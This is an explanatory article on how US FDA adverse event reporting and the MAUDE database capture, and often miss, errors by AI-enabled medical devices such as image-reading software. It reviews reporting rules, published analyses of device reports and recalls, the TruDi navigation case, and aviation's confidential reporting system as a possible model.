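# What passive adverse event reporting misses when the product is an algorithm

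## How adverse event reporting works and how an error becomes a report

Adverse event reporting is one of the main ways regulators learn that a medical product already on sale is causing harm. Someone notices a problem, suspects the product and sends a description to the manufacturer or the regulator, who looks for patterns across many such descriptions. The practice began with drugs and physical devices but now also covers software that reads medical images, where errors can go unnoticed. In a hypothetical case, an algorithm that looks for lung tumours marks a patient's chest scan clear. The radiologist sees nothing to contradict it, agrees and signs the radiology report, but the patient has a small tumour in the right lung. The patient goes home, and nobody at the hospital, the software company or the regulator knows that anything has gone wrong.

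Nobody breaks a reporting rule when an error goes unnoticed, because in the United States the legal duty to report a device problem begins only when somebody learns of it.

### Who must report, and by when

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets out its reporting rules for medical devices in Part 803 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. *Medical Device Reporting* (2021) requires reports from manufacturers, importers and "device user facilities", which include hospitals, nursing homes, surgical centres and outpatient clinics, even those that only do mammograms or CT scans. The offices of physicians, dentists and optometrists are not included. Individual clinicians and patients may report but don't have to.

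| Reporter | Death | Serious injury | Malfunction | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | To the FDA | To the FDA | To the FDA, if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury | 30 calendar days; 5 work days if the event calls for urgent remedial action or the FDA has asked for such reports |
| Importer | To the FDA and the manufacturer | To the FDA and the manufacturer | To the manufacturer only, on the same test | 30 calendar days |
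| Hospital or other user facility | To the FDA and the manufacturer | To the manufacturer, or to the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | No duty | 10 work days |
| Physician's office, individual clinician, patient | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary | None |

According to the FDA's summary for reporters, *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*, hospitals may report device malfunctions through MedWatch, the agency's voluntary channel, but do not have to. So the people best placed to see an imaging algorithm go wrong mostly have no duty to report it until a patient has been seriously harmed. A malfunction can also reach the FDA through the manufacturer, which must keep a file of written and spoken complaints about a device's performance and assess whether each one describes a reportable event. A radiologist who phones the vendor to complain about a missed nodule starts that process.

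Under these rules, a serious injury is one that threatens life, permanently damages the body or needs treatment to prevent permanent damage. The FDA treats a device as having "caused or contributed" to a death or injury if it may have been a factor, including through user error, poor design or poor labelling. The algorithm in the opening case can therefore still count as a contributor even though the radiologist agreed with it. If the tumour kills the patient, and someone at the hospital then connects the death to the cleared scan, the hospital has ten work days to report.

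However, nobody has to report an event if the available information would lead a person qualified to make a medical judgement, such as a physician, nurse, risk manager or biomedical engineer, to reasonably conclude that the device did not contribute to the harm. That conclusion is not hard to reach when the cancer was there before the scan and a radiologist also read the scan.

The FDA defines a malfunction as a device's failure to meet its performance specifications, which include every claim on its label, or otherwise to perform as intended. This definition suits a cracked pump much better than a statistical classifier. If the label states that an algorithm finds 90 of every 100 tumours, one missed tumour may be among the ten expected misses, and a manufacturer could argue in good faith that the device met its specification. Only the rate of misses over many cases could show otherwise.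 Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* that other problems with algorithms also don't fit the FDA's usual idea of a malfunction. An algorithm may do well overall but badly on a new population, a rare disorder or one racial group. It may also suffer from drift, a change over time in the patients, the data or the link between data and disease that alters its accuracy.

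Every deadline in the table runs from the day the reporter "becomes aware", so no deadline starts for an error that nobody has recognised. A reporter becomes aware when an employee acquires information that reasonably suggests a reportable event. A hospital is considered aware once its medical staff are. The information can come from almost any source, and the importer rule in the federal eCFR, *If I am an importer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*, mentions individuals and even unpublished scientific literature. A manufacturer can also become aware through its own trend analysis, if managers see in it a risk that calls for urgent action.

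### Passive reporting and the MAUDE database

In a passive reporting system, the FDA waits for reports to arrive. People often take "passive" to mean voluntary, but the system includes reports that manufacturers must file by law as well as those that patients choose to file. In active surveillance, someone looks for problems in medical records, registries or audits without waiting for a report. A stricter legal duty to report can make a passive system less voluntary, but the system remains passive because the FDA still waits for reports.

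Both mandatory and voluntary device reports have gone into a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Each record classifies the event as a malfunction, an injury or a death, has fields for its date and place and the reporter's occupation, and includes a written account of what happened. Before publication, the FDA removes trade secrets, patients' personal details and the names of people who reported voluntarily. The rules let a company report an event and deny that its device caused it, so a record in MAUDE is an allegation or a suspicion, sometimes with little evidence behind it.

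Ceross and Bergmann (2021), in *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device*, counted 5.1 million reports in MAUDE for all devices between 2015 and 2019. They also warned that nobody can use MAUDE to work out how common a type of event is, because an unknown share of events is never reported to it. MAUDE also lacks a denominator, the number of times a product was used. Forty reports about one algorithm might mean that it is bad or that thousands of hospitals use it. As Babic and colleagues point out, a high count may also mean that the manufacturer is unusually diligent about reporting. Reports can still provide a signal, which is a pattern that suggests a link between a product and a harm and calls for investigation.

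Manufacturers, clinicians and patients report adverse events involving drugs to a parallel system. In March 2026, the FDA replaced that system's database, FAERS, with the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS). AEMS also displays the vaccine reports that the agency collects with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Before the change, the agency was processing about 6 million reports a year across seven databases.

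The FDA also planned to move device reports into AEMS by the end of May 2026, which would change how people search them. The channels for submitting device reports had not changed as of June, according to MedDeviceGuide's *FDA Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Guide* (2026), a trade reference. Published research on AI devices draws on MAUDE, so the older name is still the more useful one.

### Software outside the device rules

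All of these duties attach to medical devices, and a good deal of medical software is not a device in law. Congress exempted several kinds in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* lists electronic patient records among them, along with some clinical decision support, meaning software that helps a professional to choose a diagnosis or treatment. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the guidance now in force, explains how the agency reads the exemption for decision support. The software must meet four conditions together:

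- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as an electrocardiogram trace.
- It works from medical information of the ordinary kind, such as symptoms, single test results and clinical guidelines.
- It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional, without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
- It lets the professional review the basis of each recommendation independently, so as not to rely primarily on the software.

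The tumour detector in the opening case fails the first condition, so it is a device regardless of the others. Small changes in function can change how the FDA treats a product. In one FDA example, the agency does not intend to regulate software that turns a radiologist's written findings into a draft summary with a suggested diagnosis. If the same software also analyses the image to produce the findings, it is a device under full oversight. The agency also does not intend to regulate a program that estimates a patient's future risk of a heart attack from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it will regulate one that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours.

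The FDA describes its policy on the lenient half of each pair as "enforcement discretion", not exemption. It has decided not to enforce the device requirements where software offers a single recommendation because only one is clinically appropriate. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the version published earlier in January, calls this a significant departure from the 2022 guidance, under which software had to offer more than one option. For reporting, exemption and discretion have much the same practical effect. Another law firm's note, Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains that software outside the device definition need not meet the FDA's requirements before or after it goes on sale. Reporting is one of the requirements that apply after sale.

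The fourth condition has an awkward consequence. The exemption depends on a professional who can check the software's reasoning, so the clinician becomes the main safeguard against its mistakes, and the manufacturer has no duty to report the mistakes that get past. The FDA knows that the safeguard is imperfect. Its guidance describes automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on an automated suggestion, and includes under it the failure to act because the software gave no prompt. A clinician who accepts a false all-clear has made that kind of error. (How often it happens is a matter for experiments, which a later section takes up.)

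General chatbots are even further outside the reporting system. The FDA holds that software giving medical recommendations to patients rather than professionals meets the definition of a device. But device status depends on a product's intended use, which companies can partly determine. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 with a disclaimer that it is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. *Regulation by design* (2026), a report by the consultancy Team Consulting, observes that this places it on the market as a wellness tool. The Petrie-Flom Center (2026), a health law centre at Harvard, objects that the FDA is leaving such chatbots unregulated while people routinely ask them medical questions. As long as they remain unregulated, OpenAI has no duty under Part 803 to report a wrong answer, even one that leads someone having a heart attack not to seek care. The voluntary form is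 also meant for devices and other products that the FDA regulates.

UpDoc, by contrast, is a small company whose diabetes app the FDA cleared in December 2025. Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* describes a narrow design in which a fixed algorithm calculates the insulin dose and a language model only handles the conversation. UpDoc sells a device, so it has a manufacturer's duty to report adverse events. If both products gave the same patient the same bad advice about insulin, only UpDoc would have to tell the regulator.

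The FDA is considering what to do about generative AI but has not yet changed any rule. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on the subject. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* that, under this paper, the agency would evaluate the finished product as people will use it, not just the underlying model. The agency also asks how to monitor such products once they are on sale. Lenz (2026) stresses in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the paper is a set of 26 questions for comment, not draft or final guidance.

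### Four steps from an error to a report

Where the software is a device, an error still has to pass four steps before it appears in the database. Someone notices that the output was wrong. Someone attributes the problem to the product, as opposed to the disease, a colleague or bad luck. Someone judges it reportable under the definitions above. And someone files. These need not be the same person: a radiologist may do the noticing, and the vendor's complaints staff the judging and filing. But each step can only work on what the one before it let through, so the probabilities multiply:

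expected reports = errors × P(notice) × P(attribute) × P(judge reportable) × P(file)

Each probability after the first is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. The figures below are invented and compare 1,000 occasions when the software freezes with 1,000 when it misses a finding. Later sections test the steps against evidence.

| | 1,000 software freezes | 1,000 missed findings |
|---|---|---|
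| Someone notices | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Someone attributes it to the product | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Someone judges it reportable | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Someone files | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **Expected reports** | **about 43** | **0.3** |
| Expected reports if filing rises fivefold, to 0.5 | about 214 | 1.5 |

Of the 1,000 freezes, users notice 950 and blame the software for 855. They judge about 428 of those reportable and file about 43 reports. Of the 1,000 missed findings, only 50 come to light. Someone traces 10 of those to the algorithm and judges 3 reportable, which leads to less than one report on average.

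The filing rate is the same in both columns, so it explains none of the gap. Freezes produce about 140 times as many reports as missed findings because of differences in noticing (a factor of 19), attribution (4.5) and judgement (about 1.7), which multiply together. A campaign that made people file five times as often would appear successful because it would add some 172 reports to the database, but only about one of them would concern a missed finding. Even if people filed a report for every event they judged reportable, the 1,000 missed findings would yield only three reports.

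With an average of 0.3 reports, the most likely number is zero. If the errors are independent of one another, the chance that 1,000 missed findings produce no reports in the database is about 74%. If the filing rate were five times as high, the chance would still be about 22%.

Passive reporting can still be useful despite these low numbers. If users noticed half of the missed findings instead of one in twenty, expected reports would rise tenfold, to three, even if users were no more willing to file. A single well-documented death can also prompt an investigation without a pattern of similar cases. Errors are often not independent, so a hospital that finds one bad miss may review a year of scans and find dozens more, although such a review is active surveillance rather than passive reporting.

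### Caught errors and silent failures

Suppose the radiologist in the opening case had spotted the tumour that the algorithm missed and written it into the report. That would be a caught error, a wrong output that a user recognises and corrects before it causes harm. In the case as first told, the miss is a silent failure, which means that nobody recognises the output as wrong when they use it, whether or not harm follows. A silent failure may also be harmless, if the tumour would never have troubled the patient. People who discuss reporting sometimes group the two as "errors without harm", but a user knows there is something to report only when the error is caught.

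A radiologist who catches an algorithm's error may well not report it, because the hospital has no duty to report a malfunction, the patient is fine and there are more scans to read. But the radiologist knows what happened and could describe it in two minutes, so a shorter form or a better reason to fill it in might produce a report. Neither would help with a silent failure, because the radiologist doesn't know that anything went wrong.

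Whether an algorithm's error is discovered depends partly on whether it was a false alarm or a false all-clear. A false alarm usually leads to another test, which reveals the patient's actual condition. A false all-clear tends to prevent the further testing that would have been the best chance of discovering the mistake.

Some silent failures are discovered later. Babic and colleagues describe a report about a patient whose heart-scan analysis came back negative. The result was questioned only after serious chest pain led to another scan. An error found this late is harder to attribute to the algorithm, because the clinician who discovers it may work at a different hospital and may see only a radiologist's signature on the old report, with no sign that an algorithm was used. Errors discovered this way also disproportionately involve patients who got worse. If the disease progresses slowly,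 or the patient dies of something else first, nobody has reason to look at the old scan again.

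## What the FDA's reports on AI-enabled devices contain

An error that passes all four steps becomes a record in MAUDE. Since 2023, several research groups and Reuters have searched the database for records about devices that use AI. Their totals range from 266 reports to 1,401, and many of the reports concern broken machinery, failed scans and doubtful blood sugar readings. Only one report in the set of 266 involves software for detecting suspicious areas in an image, the kind of product that missed the tumour in the opening case.

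### How researchers find the reports

MAUDE users cannot simply filter for reports on AI-enabled devices. Ong, Kale and colleagues (2026) describe this difficulty in *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*, after searching regulators' databases in the United States, Europe and Australia. The standard vocabularies for naming devices contain no AI terms. The FDA keeps a separate, hand-compiled list of AI-enabled devices, but its threshold for inclusion is unclear. After checking the supporting documents for some entries, Ong and colleagues doubted that all of them belonged on the list. They also tried to sort adverse event reports with automated text analysis, but it was not accurate enough.

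Researchers therefore start from a list of devices and look up each one by its FDA clearance number or by its name and manufacturer. Both methods miss reports, because few reports carry a clearance number and a product's name can change between versions or countries.

The choice of what counts as AI can matter even more. The researchers who assembled the 266 reports checked every device's FDA documents and marketing material for evidence of machine learning. They excluded blood glucose meters, which had dominated their search results, because nothing in the meters' approvals indicated machine learning, even though separate AI software could analyse the readings. Babic and colleagues kept a glucose monitor made by DarioHealth, which accounts for 275 of their 943 reports (29%) and which the stricter rule might have excluded.

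In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) matched devices to MAUDE by clearance number. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) searched by name and counted devices instead of reports. They also searched the websites of regulators in 18 European countries for field safety notices, the letters in which manufacturers announce corrective action. In *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024) asked only which reports about AI-enabled devices had anything to do with the AI. The largest total comes from Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), an investigation that also drew on lawsuits and interviews.

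| Analysis | Devices and period | Total | Why the total is hard to compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| The set of 266 | 508 devices from earlier lists; reports from January 2015 to October 2021 | 266 reports on 25 devices | Leaves out any device without confirmed machine learning |
| Handley and colleagues | Devices with AI or machine learning | 429 reports | Sorts reports by whether AI may have played a part |
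| Babic and colleagues | 823 devices; reports from 2010 to 2023 | 943 reports | Includes glucose monitors; covers only one route to market |
| Lin and colleagues | 691 devices cleared by July 2023; search in November 2024 | 489 reports on 36 devices | Loses reports that lack the right clearance number |
| Ren and colleagues | 903 devices authorised by August 2024; reports to the same month | 52 devices with a MAUDE report | Counts devices, so one report weighs as much as a hundred |
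| Reuters | 1,357 devices on the FDA's list; reports from 2021 to October 2025 | At least 1,401 reports | Covers more devices and later years |

The totals can differ widely even for a single type of product. Software that simulates blood flow in the heart's arteries accounts for two of the 266 reports. Babic and colleagues found 101 under the product code of one such program, HeartFlow. Some of those may date from 2022 or 2023, after the earlier search ended, but the search method probably explains part of the difference.

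The number of reports can also differ from the number of events. The FDA sometimes receives several reports about one incident, which inflates the count. But it also lets manufacturers of eligible devices group certain malfunctions into a summary instead of filing each one separately, which lowers it. According to Ren and colleagues, 552 of their 903 devices are eligible.

Lin and colleagues found reports for 5.2% of devices and Ren and colleagues for 5.8%, even though they matched reports to devices differently. About 19 in 20 AI-enabled devices therefore have no report that a researcher can find. When Ren and colleagues added the European notices, 826 of the 903 devices still had neither a report nor a notice.

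### What the reports describe

The 266 reports give the most detailed picture of what goes wrong, because two reviewers independently read each one and classified its cause and consequences. One model of mammography machine accounts for 184 of them (69%). In 218 reports (82%), the problem was getting data into the device, and in 203 of those the device captured no data. Scanner arms moved without a command, compression plates came loose, and scans stopped halfway. A compression plate that releases during a biopsy is a serious problem, but its cause is probably the machinery rather than the algorithm.

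Only 25 reports, about 9%, describe errors in the algorithm's own processing. They include wrong measurements of heart rate and bladder volume, higher insulin doses than expected, and a contraceptive app that predicted ovulation incorrectly. One concerns a patient who had just had a heart attack. The software estimated blood flow in two heart arteries at 0.83 and 0.92, on a scale where 1 means no obstruction, which indicated no significant problem. A second analysis gave one value below 0.50 and another of 0.74, and doctors performed an emergency procedure to reopen an artery. The report leaves out whether the first result affected the patient's care.

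Manufacturers filed 241 of the 266 reports, hospitals and other user facilities filed 11, and people with no duty to report filed the remaining 14. Eleven of the 266 reports describe near misses, in which a user recognised a problem, such as an excessive dose of insulin or radiation, and stopped it from reaching the patient. That is very few for 25 devices over almost seven years. Either users rarely catch such errors or, more plausibly, they correct them without reporting them.

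Of the 43 reports of actual harm, 23 involve extra exposure to X-rays, usually because a failed scan had to be repeated. Problems with how someone used the device ("use problems") make up only 18 of the 266 reports (7%), but 10 of those 18 describe harm, compared with 33 of the 248 reports of device problems. Reports of use problems were 4.2 times as likely to describe harm (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 7).

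That ratio describes reports, and differences in what gets reported could be enough to make use problems look more dangerous than they are. A person who misuses a device without hurting anyone has little reason to tell the manufacturer. But a machine that breaks down needs a repair, so the manufacturer hears about it whether or not it hurt someone.

Five of the use problems involve a home heart monitor that looks for irregular rhythms. Each user received the result "normal sinus rhythm" during a heart attack. One delayed seeking care, and another called an ambulance anyway. People learned that the reassurance was false only because a heart attack is hard to miss. The manufacturer attributed these events to user error because the labelling states that the monitor does not detect heart attacks. It also pointed out that the heart's rhythm can remain normal during one. The algorithm may have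 been right about the rhythm while the user drew the wrong conclusion.

Babic and colleagues found a different mix of devices, but a similar concentration of reports in a few products. Of their 943 reports, 319 concern a bioMérieux laboratory system that identifies microbes, and 275 concern the Dario glucose monitor. These two product codes account for 63% of the reports, and adding HeartFlow and one more code brings the share to about 82%. Most of the bioMérieux reports describe the system naming the wrong microbe, apparently because its library of known profiles was incomplete. Many of the Dario reports describe incorrect readings, sometimes because of user error.

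Wrong outputs do appear in MAUDE, and in one set of reports they are common. People can often check the outputs of the products involved. A laboratory can identify a microbe by another method, a person with diabetes can repeat a reading, and a cardiologist can follow up a HeartFlow result by examining the arteries directly. This might explain why these products have so many reports and image-reading software has so few, although heavy use or a conscientious manufacturer would also produce high counts.

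Readers of these reports often can't tell whether the AI contributed to an event. Handley and colleagues judged that 108 of their 429 reports (25.2%) were possibly related to AI and that another 148 (34.5%) contained too little information to decide. Because even the 108 are only possibly related, the true number of AI-related reports could be anywhere from a few to 256. Reuters found that at least 115 of its 1,401 reports (8%) mention problems with software, algorithms or programming. A search for such words misses any report by someone who saw a wrong result and didn't know that software had produced it.

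*From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Sebin, 2026) reviewed several of these analyses and concluded that they show AI-enabled devices can be involved in injuries, but not how often. Reports rarely separate the AI's role from that of the hardware, data transfer, the clinic's routines or the user.

### Missing and misclassified data

Reporters often leave out details that would help an investigator. In the 943 reports that Babic and colleagues examined, the field for the event's location is always empty or marked "no information". The date of the event is missing from 32% and the reporter's occupation from 30%. These gaps are more common for AI devices than for devices in general, where the location is missing from 90.1% of reports, the date from 21.9% and the occupation from 12.7%.

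Location matters more for an algorithm than for most equipment, because an algorithm can work well at one hospital and badly at another with different scanners or patients. With the location blank, an outside researcher can't tell whether ten reports of missed findings came from one hospital or ten. The software version matters for similar reasons. Sebin and Sebin cite a 2026 analysis of radiology AI devices in which 44.9% had received version updates, and they note that the available records only partly connect versions to adverse events.

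Manufacturers don't always have the missing details either. DarioHealth wrote in one report that the customer had refused to troubleshoot with its staff, and in another that several attempts to follow up had gone unanswered. Vague reports can still be a warning. Ren and colleagues found 18 devices with a report or notice under the code for "insufficient information", and manufacturers had recalled nine of them. After adjustment for other characteristics, the estimated risk of recall was about three times as high, but the association is uncertain because the credible interval, 0.90 to 12.87, includes no increase.

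Even completed fields can mislead. Two of the 943 reports are labelled "death", both for the Dario monitor, but the evidence links neither death to the device. In November 2018 a woman called the company to report that her husband, a customer, had died, and it later emerged that his death was unrelated to the device. In February 2019 a man reported the death of his wife, also a customer. She had had many health complications, and nothing suggested that the monitor was involved.

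A report's category can also understate the harm it describes. One of the 266 reports came from an anonymous volunteer and concerned a program that calculates insulin doses. The volunteer wrote that it lowered patients' blood sugar too aggressively, at twice the rate seen in other hospitals, and mentioned several bad outcomes, including a death. The report is categorized as "other", so a search for deaths would miss it. The manufacturer could not confirm the events. The report is unusual because the volunteer had compared one hospital's results with those of others and described a pattern that no single patient's record would show.

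The false negative from the previous section, which came to light only after the patient had serious chest pain, is harder to classify. It came from a HeartFlow analysis in January 2019. After a CT scan revealed the error, doctors sent the patient for urgent cardiac catheterisation, in which they pass a thin tube into the heart. MAUDE lists the event as an injury. HeartFlow investigated and concluded that an analyst had made a mistake and that the software had worked properly.

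Babic and colleagues consider "injury" the wrong category because the device did not cause the harm. They had expected uncertainty about responsibility to suppress reports, but here it seemed to have produced an unnecessary one. That conclusion is open to doubt, because under the FDA's rules a device can contribute to an injury through user error, so the company had good reason to file. It also made no difference to the patient whether a person or a program had made the mistake, since the product's result was a false all-clear either way.

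Whether to count this case depends on the researcher's purpose. A researcher counting algorithm failures from the category alone would wrongly include it, but one who excluded every event involving human error would lose one of the few documented cases in which a patient received false reassurance from an AI-enabled product. To classify it correctly, a researcher has to read the full account and trust the manufacturer's investigation, because nobody independent has examined what happened.

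### Recalled devices that nobody had reported

Recalls are a rough check on the reports, because a manufacturer that recalls a device has acknowledged a problem with it. (A recall doesn't always remove the product from use, and for software it may only mean a correction.) If reports were a good warning system, most recalled devices would have at least one.

In two studies, most recalled devices had no adverse event report. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of the 903 devices in the study by Ren and colleagues, and 22 of the 43 had neither a MAUDE report nor a European safety notice. Another seven had a notice but no MAUDE report, so 29 of the 43 (67%) were missing from MAUDE. Lin and colleagues found a similar proportion, with no report for 26 of 40 recalled devices (65%).

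Reports are still informative when they exist. In Lin and colleagues' data, manufacturers had recalled 39% of devices with at least one report and 4% of those without. The figures from Ren and colleagues work out to 27% and 3%. A regulator with limited staff would do well to look first at devices with reports, as long as it did not treat a lack of reports as evidence that the other devices were safe.

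This comparison could make MAUDE look either worse or better than it is. Some of the devices counted as having no reports may have reports that the researchers failed to match, for example because the hospital used an older product name. But neither study required reports to come before the recall, so a device would count as having reports even if customers complained only because of the recall. The share of recalled devices with a useful early report could therefore be smaller than a third.

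The reasons for recalls also differ from the problems in the reports. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found 182 recall events affecting 60 of 950 devices, counting each pairing of a recall with a device as one event. Manufacturers attributed 109 of them, or 60%, to diagnostic or measurement errors. Only 9% of the 266 MAUDE reports described errors by the algorithm. The categories don't match exactly, since a faulty sensor can also cause a measurement error, but the large gap suggests that manufacturers often discover wrong outputs in ways MAUDE doesn't record, such as their own testing.

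One recall in Lin and colleagues' list is close to the opening case. The manufacturer acted because the device had low sensitivity. It missed too many of the cases it was supposed to find, which delayed diagnosis and treatment. Lin and colleagues list no patient harm for that recall. Another manufacturer recalled software that could show a different patient's images when a doctor compared scans. A doctor might notice the wrong patient's scan, but low sensitivity can be detected only by comparing many results with the patients' actual conditions.

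Lee and colleagues found that 43% of the recall events occurred within a year of the device's clearance, about twice the proportion for all devices cleared through the 510(k) route. This route requires a manufacturer to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, but does not require a prospective test on patients. Devices without any reported clinical validation were more likely to be recalled, with an odds ratio of 2.8. The low number of reports therefore does not show that the devices were thoroughly tested before sale.

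### The TruDi navigation system

Some AI-enabled devices accumulate reports quickly. The main case in the Reuters investigation is the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. In 2021 its seller, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to the system. The new software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses.

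By then TruDi had been on sale for about three years, and the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. After the change, the FDA received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. These reports describe injuries to at least ten people between late 2021 and November 2025, most of which allegedly occurred after the system gave surgeons wrong information about where their instruments were. In one case a surgeon punctured the base of a patient's skull. Two other patients had strokes after injuries to a major artery, and both have sued, alleging that the AI contributed.

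Acclarent denies the allegations in both lawsuits. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the reports "do nothing more than indicate that a TruDi system was in use" during an operation in which something went wrong. Integra also said that no credible evidence connects the system or its AI to any of the injuries. Reuters could not verify the lawsuits' claims.

The manufacturer is right that a single report can't prove the AI caused an injury. Damage to an artery is a known but rare complication of sinus surgery, even without AI. Even if TruDi did show an instrument in the wrong place, the cause might be the tracking equipment, which the system already had before 2021, rather than the new software.

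The increase is harder to dismiss, because reports rose from fewer than three a year (eight in about three years) to 25 a year (100 in about four years). Greater use alone would explain this only if surgeons used TruDi about nine times as often after the change. That is possible for a product with a new selling point, but nobody can check it in MAUDE, which doesn't record the number of operations.

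Other explanations are possible. *Adverse Event Landscape of Pulsed Field Ablation Catheters* (2026), a MAUDE study of devices that treat irregular heartbeats, lists time on the market, the number of procedures and manufacturers' reporting practices as reasons comparisons mislead. TruDi changed owners during the period, and reporting practices may have changed with them. *Device and Patient-Related Complications of Renal Denervation for Uncontrolled Hypertension* (2026) adds "stimulated reporting", in which publicity or a lawsuit, for example, prompts people to file reports they would not otherwise have filed.

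The reports are still useful. A jump of this size after a software change is a signal, and it gives the FDA a reason to ask Integra for the number of operations, the software version used in each case and the system's own records. Passive reporting did bring the injuries to official attention, but a surgical team could hardly overlook them, and the surgeon already knew which equipment was in use.

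The same investigation found one person's complaint to the FDA that Sonio Detect, which helps to analyse ultrasound images in pregnancy, was labelling fetal structures as the wrong body parts. The report mentions no harm to a patient, and Samsung Medison, which owns Sonio, told Reuters that it does not indicate a safety issue. The error seems to have been caught because someone who knew fetal anatomy could see on the screen that the label was wrong.

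According to at least 16 other reports, Medtronic's implanted heart monitors failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Again, no injuries were reported. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that the device had missed only one event. It attributed some of the others to data display problems and told the FDA that user confusion had caused some. The company declined to explain each incident fully. If Medtronic is right, counting all 16 as missed events would overstate the number of misses sixteenfold, but outsiders have no data to check this.

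### What a count of reports can mean

AI-enabled devices may well have few reports because they rarely fail. Lin and colleagues note that these devices have lower rates of adverse events and recalls than other devices that reached the market by the same route, such as surgical and implantable ones. More than three-quarters of the devices in their study are for radiology, where a specialist normally looks at the image as well. Software alone also can't overheat or strike a patient. Ren and colleagues found that manufacturers had recalled 2.1% of the standalone software products in their study, compared with 12.1% of those that combined software with hardware.

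A high count can also have a harmless explanation. One Dario customer who reported a false result had used an expired test strip. A company that files such cases will have more entries in MAUDE than one that replaces the strips without filing a report. By contrast, the WAVE Clinical Platform, which lets hospital staff monitor patients remotely, has only two reports in Babic and colleagues' data. In both, the system had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people, a fault that could kill someone if it happened again.

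But standalone software may instead have few reports because its mistakes are hard to see, since it has no moving parts to fail in front of a user. A radiologist's second look catches some errors, but it can also give everyone confidence in a wrong result. Some problems also produce no incident to report. Babic and colleagues give the hypothetical example of triage software so unhelpful that doctors ignore it. They also argue that a single probabilistic prediction often can't be called wrong.

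The number of reports depends on how often people use a device, how often it is wrong and what share of its errors are reported. MAUDE contains only the resulting reports. The three invented devices below have very different records but the same number of reports. Device A's share of errors reported is the same as for missed findings in the previous section's example, and device B's is close to the share for software freezes.

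| Device | Uses | Errors | Share of errors that become reports | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: errors are hard to notice | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 0.03% | 6 |
| B: errors are rare and obvious | 1,000,000 | 150 | 4% | 6 |
| C: few users, diligent manufacturer | 10,000 | 200 | 3% | 6 |

In this example, the usual remedy of dividing reports by uses would mislead the FDA. Device C would appear a hundred times worse than device A, although both are wrong 2% of the time. Devices A and B would still look identical, although A makes about 133 times as many errors. To tell them apart, someone would have to count the errors in a sample of each device's outputs, including outputs that nobody had complained about.

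## The case for repairing reporting

An audit of a sample of outputs can show how often an algorithm is wrong, but usually not why. Suppose an audit finds that a lung algorithm misses twice as many tumours at one hospital as at another. The cause might be an older scanner, a setting that a technician changed, or staff who send the software the wrong series of images. Somebody at the hospital may already know the cause, and people who want to repair reporting rather than replace it think regulators should make it much easier for that person to tell them. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, which describes the main US system for confidential aviation reports, says that to learn more about events, "the best approach is simply to ask those involved".

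A written account can also reveal a problem that nobody thought to measure. Babic and colleagues imagine a program that predicts diabetes risk and displays it as log odds, a statistical scale that most people have trouble converting into a probability. A score of 0.4 means a probability of about 60%, but a busy doctor could easily take it for 40%. An audit of the predictions would find nothing wrong, but a doctor who discovered the misunderstanding could explain it in a sentence. Babic and colleagues doubt that even a modified database like MAUDE could handle such cases well, because nothing has malfunctioned. That doubt applies less to a reporting channel that accepts any account of confusion or risk.

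Clinicians also know about errors they catch before a patient is harmed, but this knowledge often stays within the department. TechNation, a trade magazine for hospital technology staff, quotes a clinician's answer to a question about a faulty device: "we see that problem all the time, but we figured out a workaround". The workaround may protect that department's patients, but staff at other hospitals have to discover the problem for themselves.

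Several people may each know part of what happened. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examines reporting in nine safety-critical US industries and recommends collecting reports from several kinds of people. It cites a study of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft, which estimated that 91% of collisions reached the aviation regulator's reporting systems. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7% that someone else had also filed. When a tumour is missed, the radiologist might know what the software displayed, the IT department might know that the software was updated the night before, and a pathologist might learn months later that the patient had cancer. The 91% rate can't be assumed for algorithms, because a bird hitting an aircraft is much easier to notice than a missed tumour.

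### How aviation collects near misses

In October 1974 a United Airlines crew had an incident that foreshadowed the crash of TWA Flight 514 that December, but United had shared information about it only within the company. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, and NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in April 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics can use it to report anything they believe compromised safety.

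Two NASA analysts read each report within five working days, and one may phone the reporter for details. NASA then returns the part of the form with the reporter's name on it, which serves as proof of filing, and destroys the original report. NASA cannot order anyone to fix a hazard, so it sends an alert without identifying details to an organisation that can. One alert in 2023 concerned two charts that showed different directions for the same holding pattern, the loop that aircraft fly while they wait. The FAA confirmed the discrepancy and expected to correct the charts.

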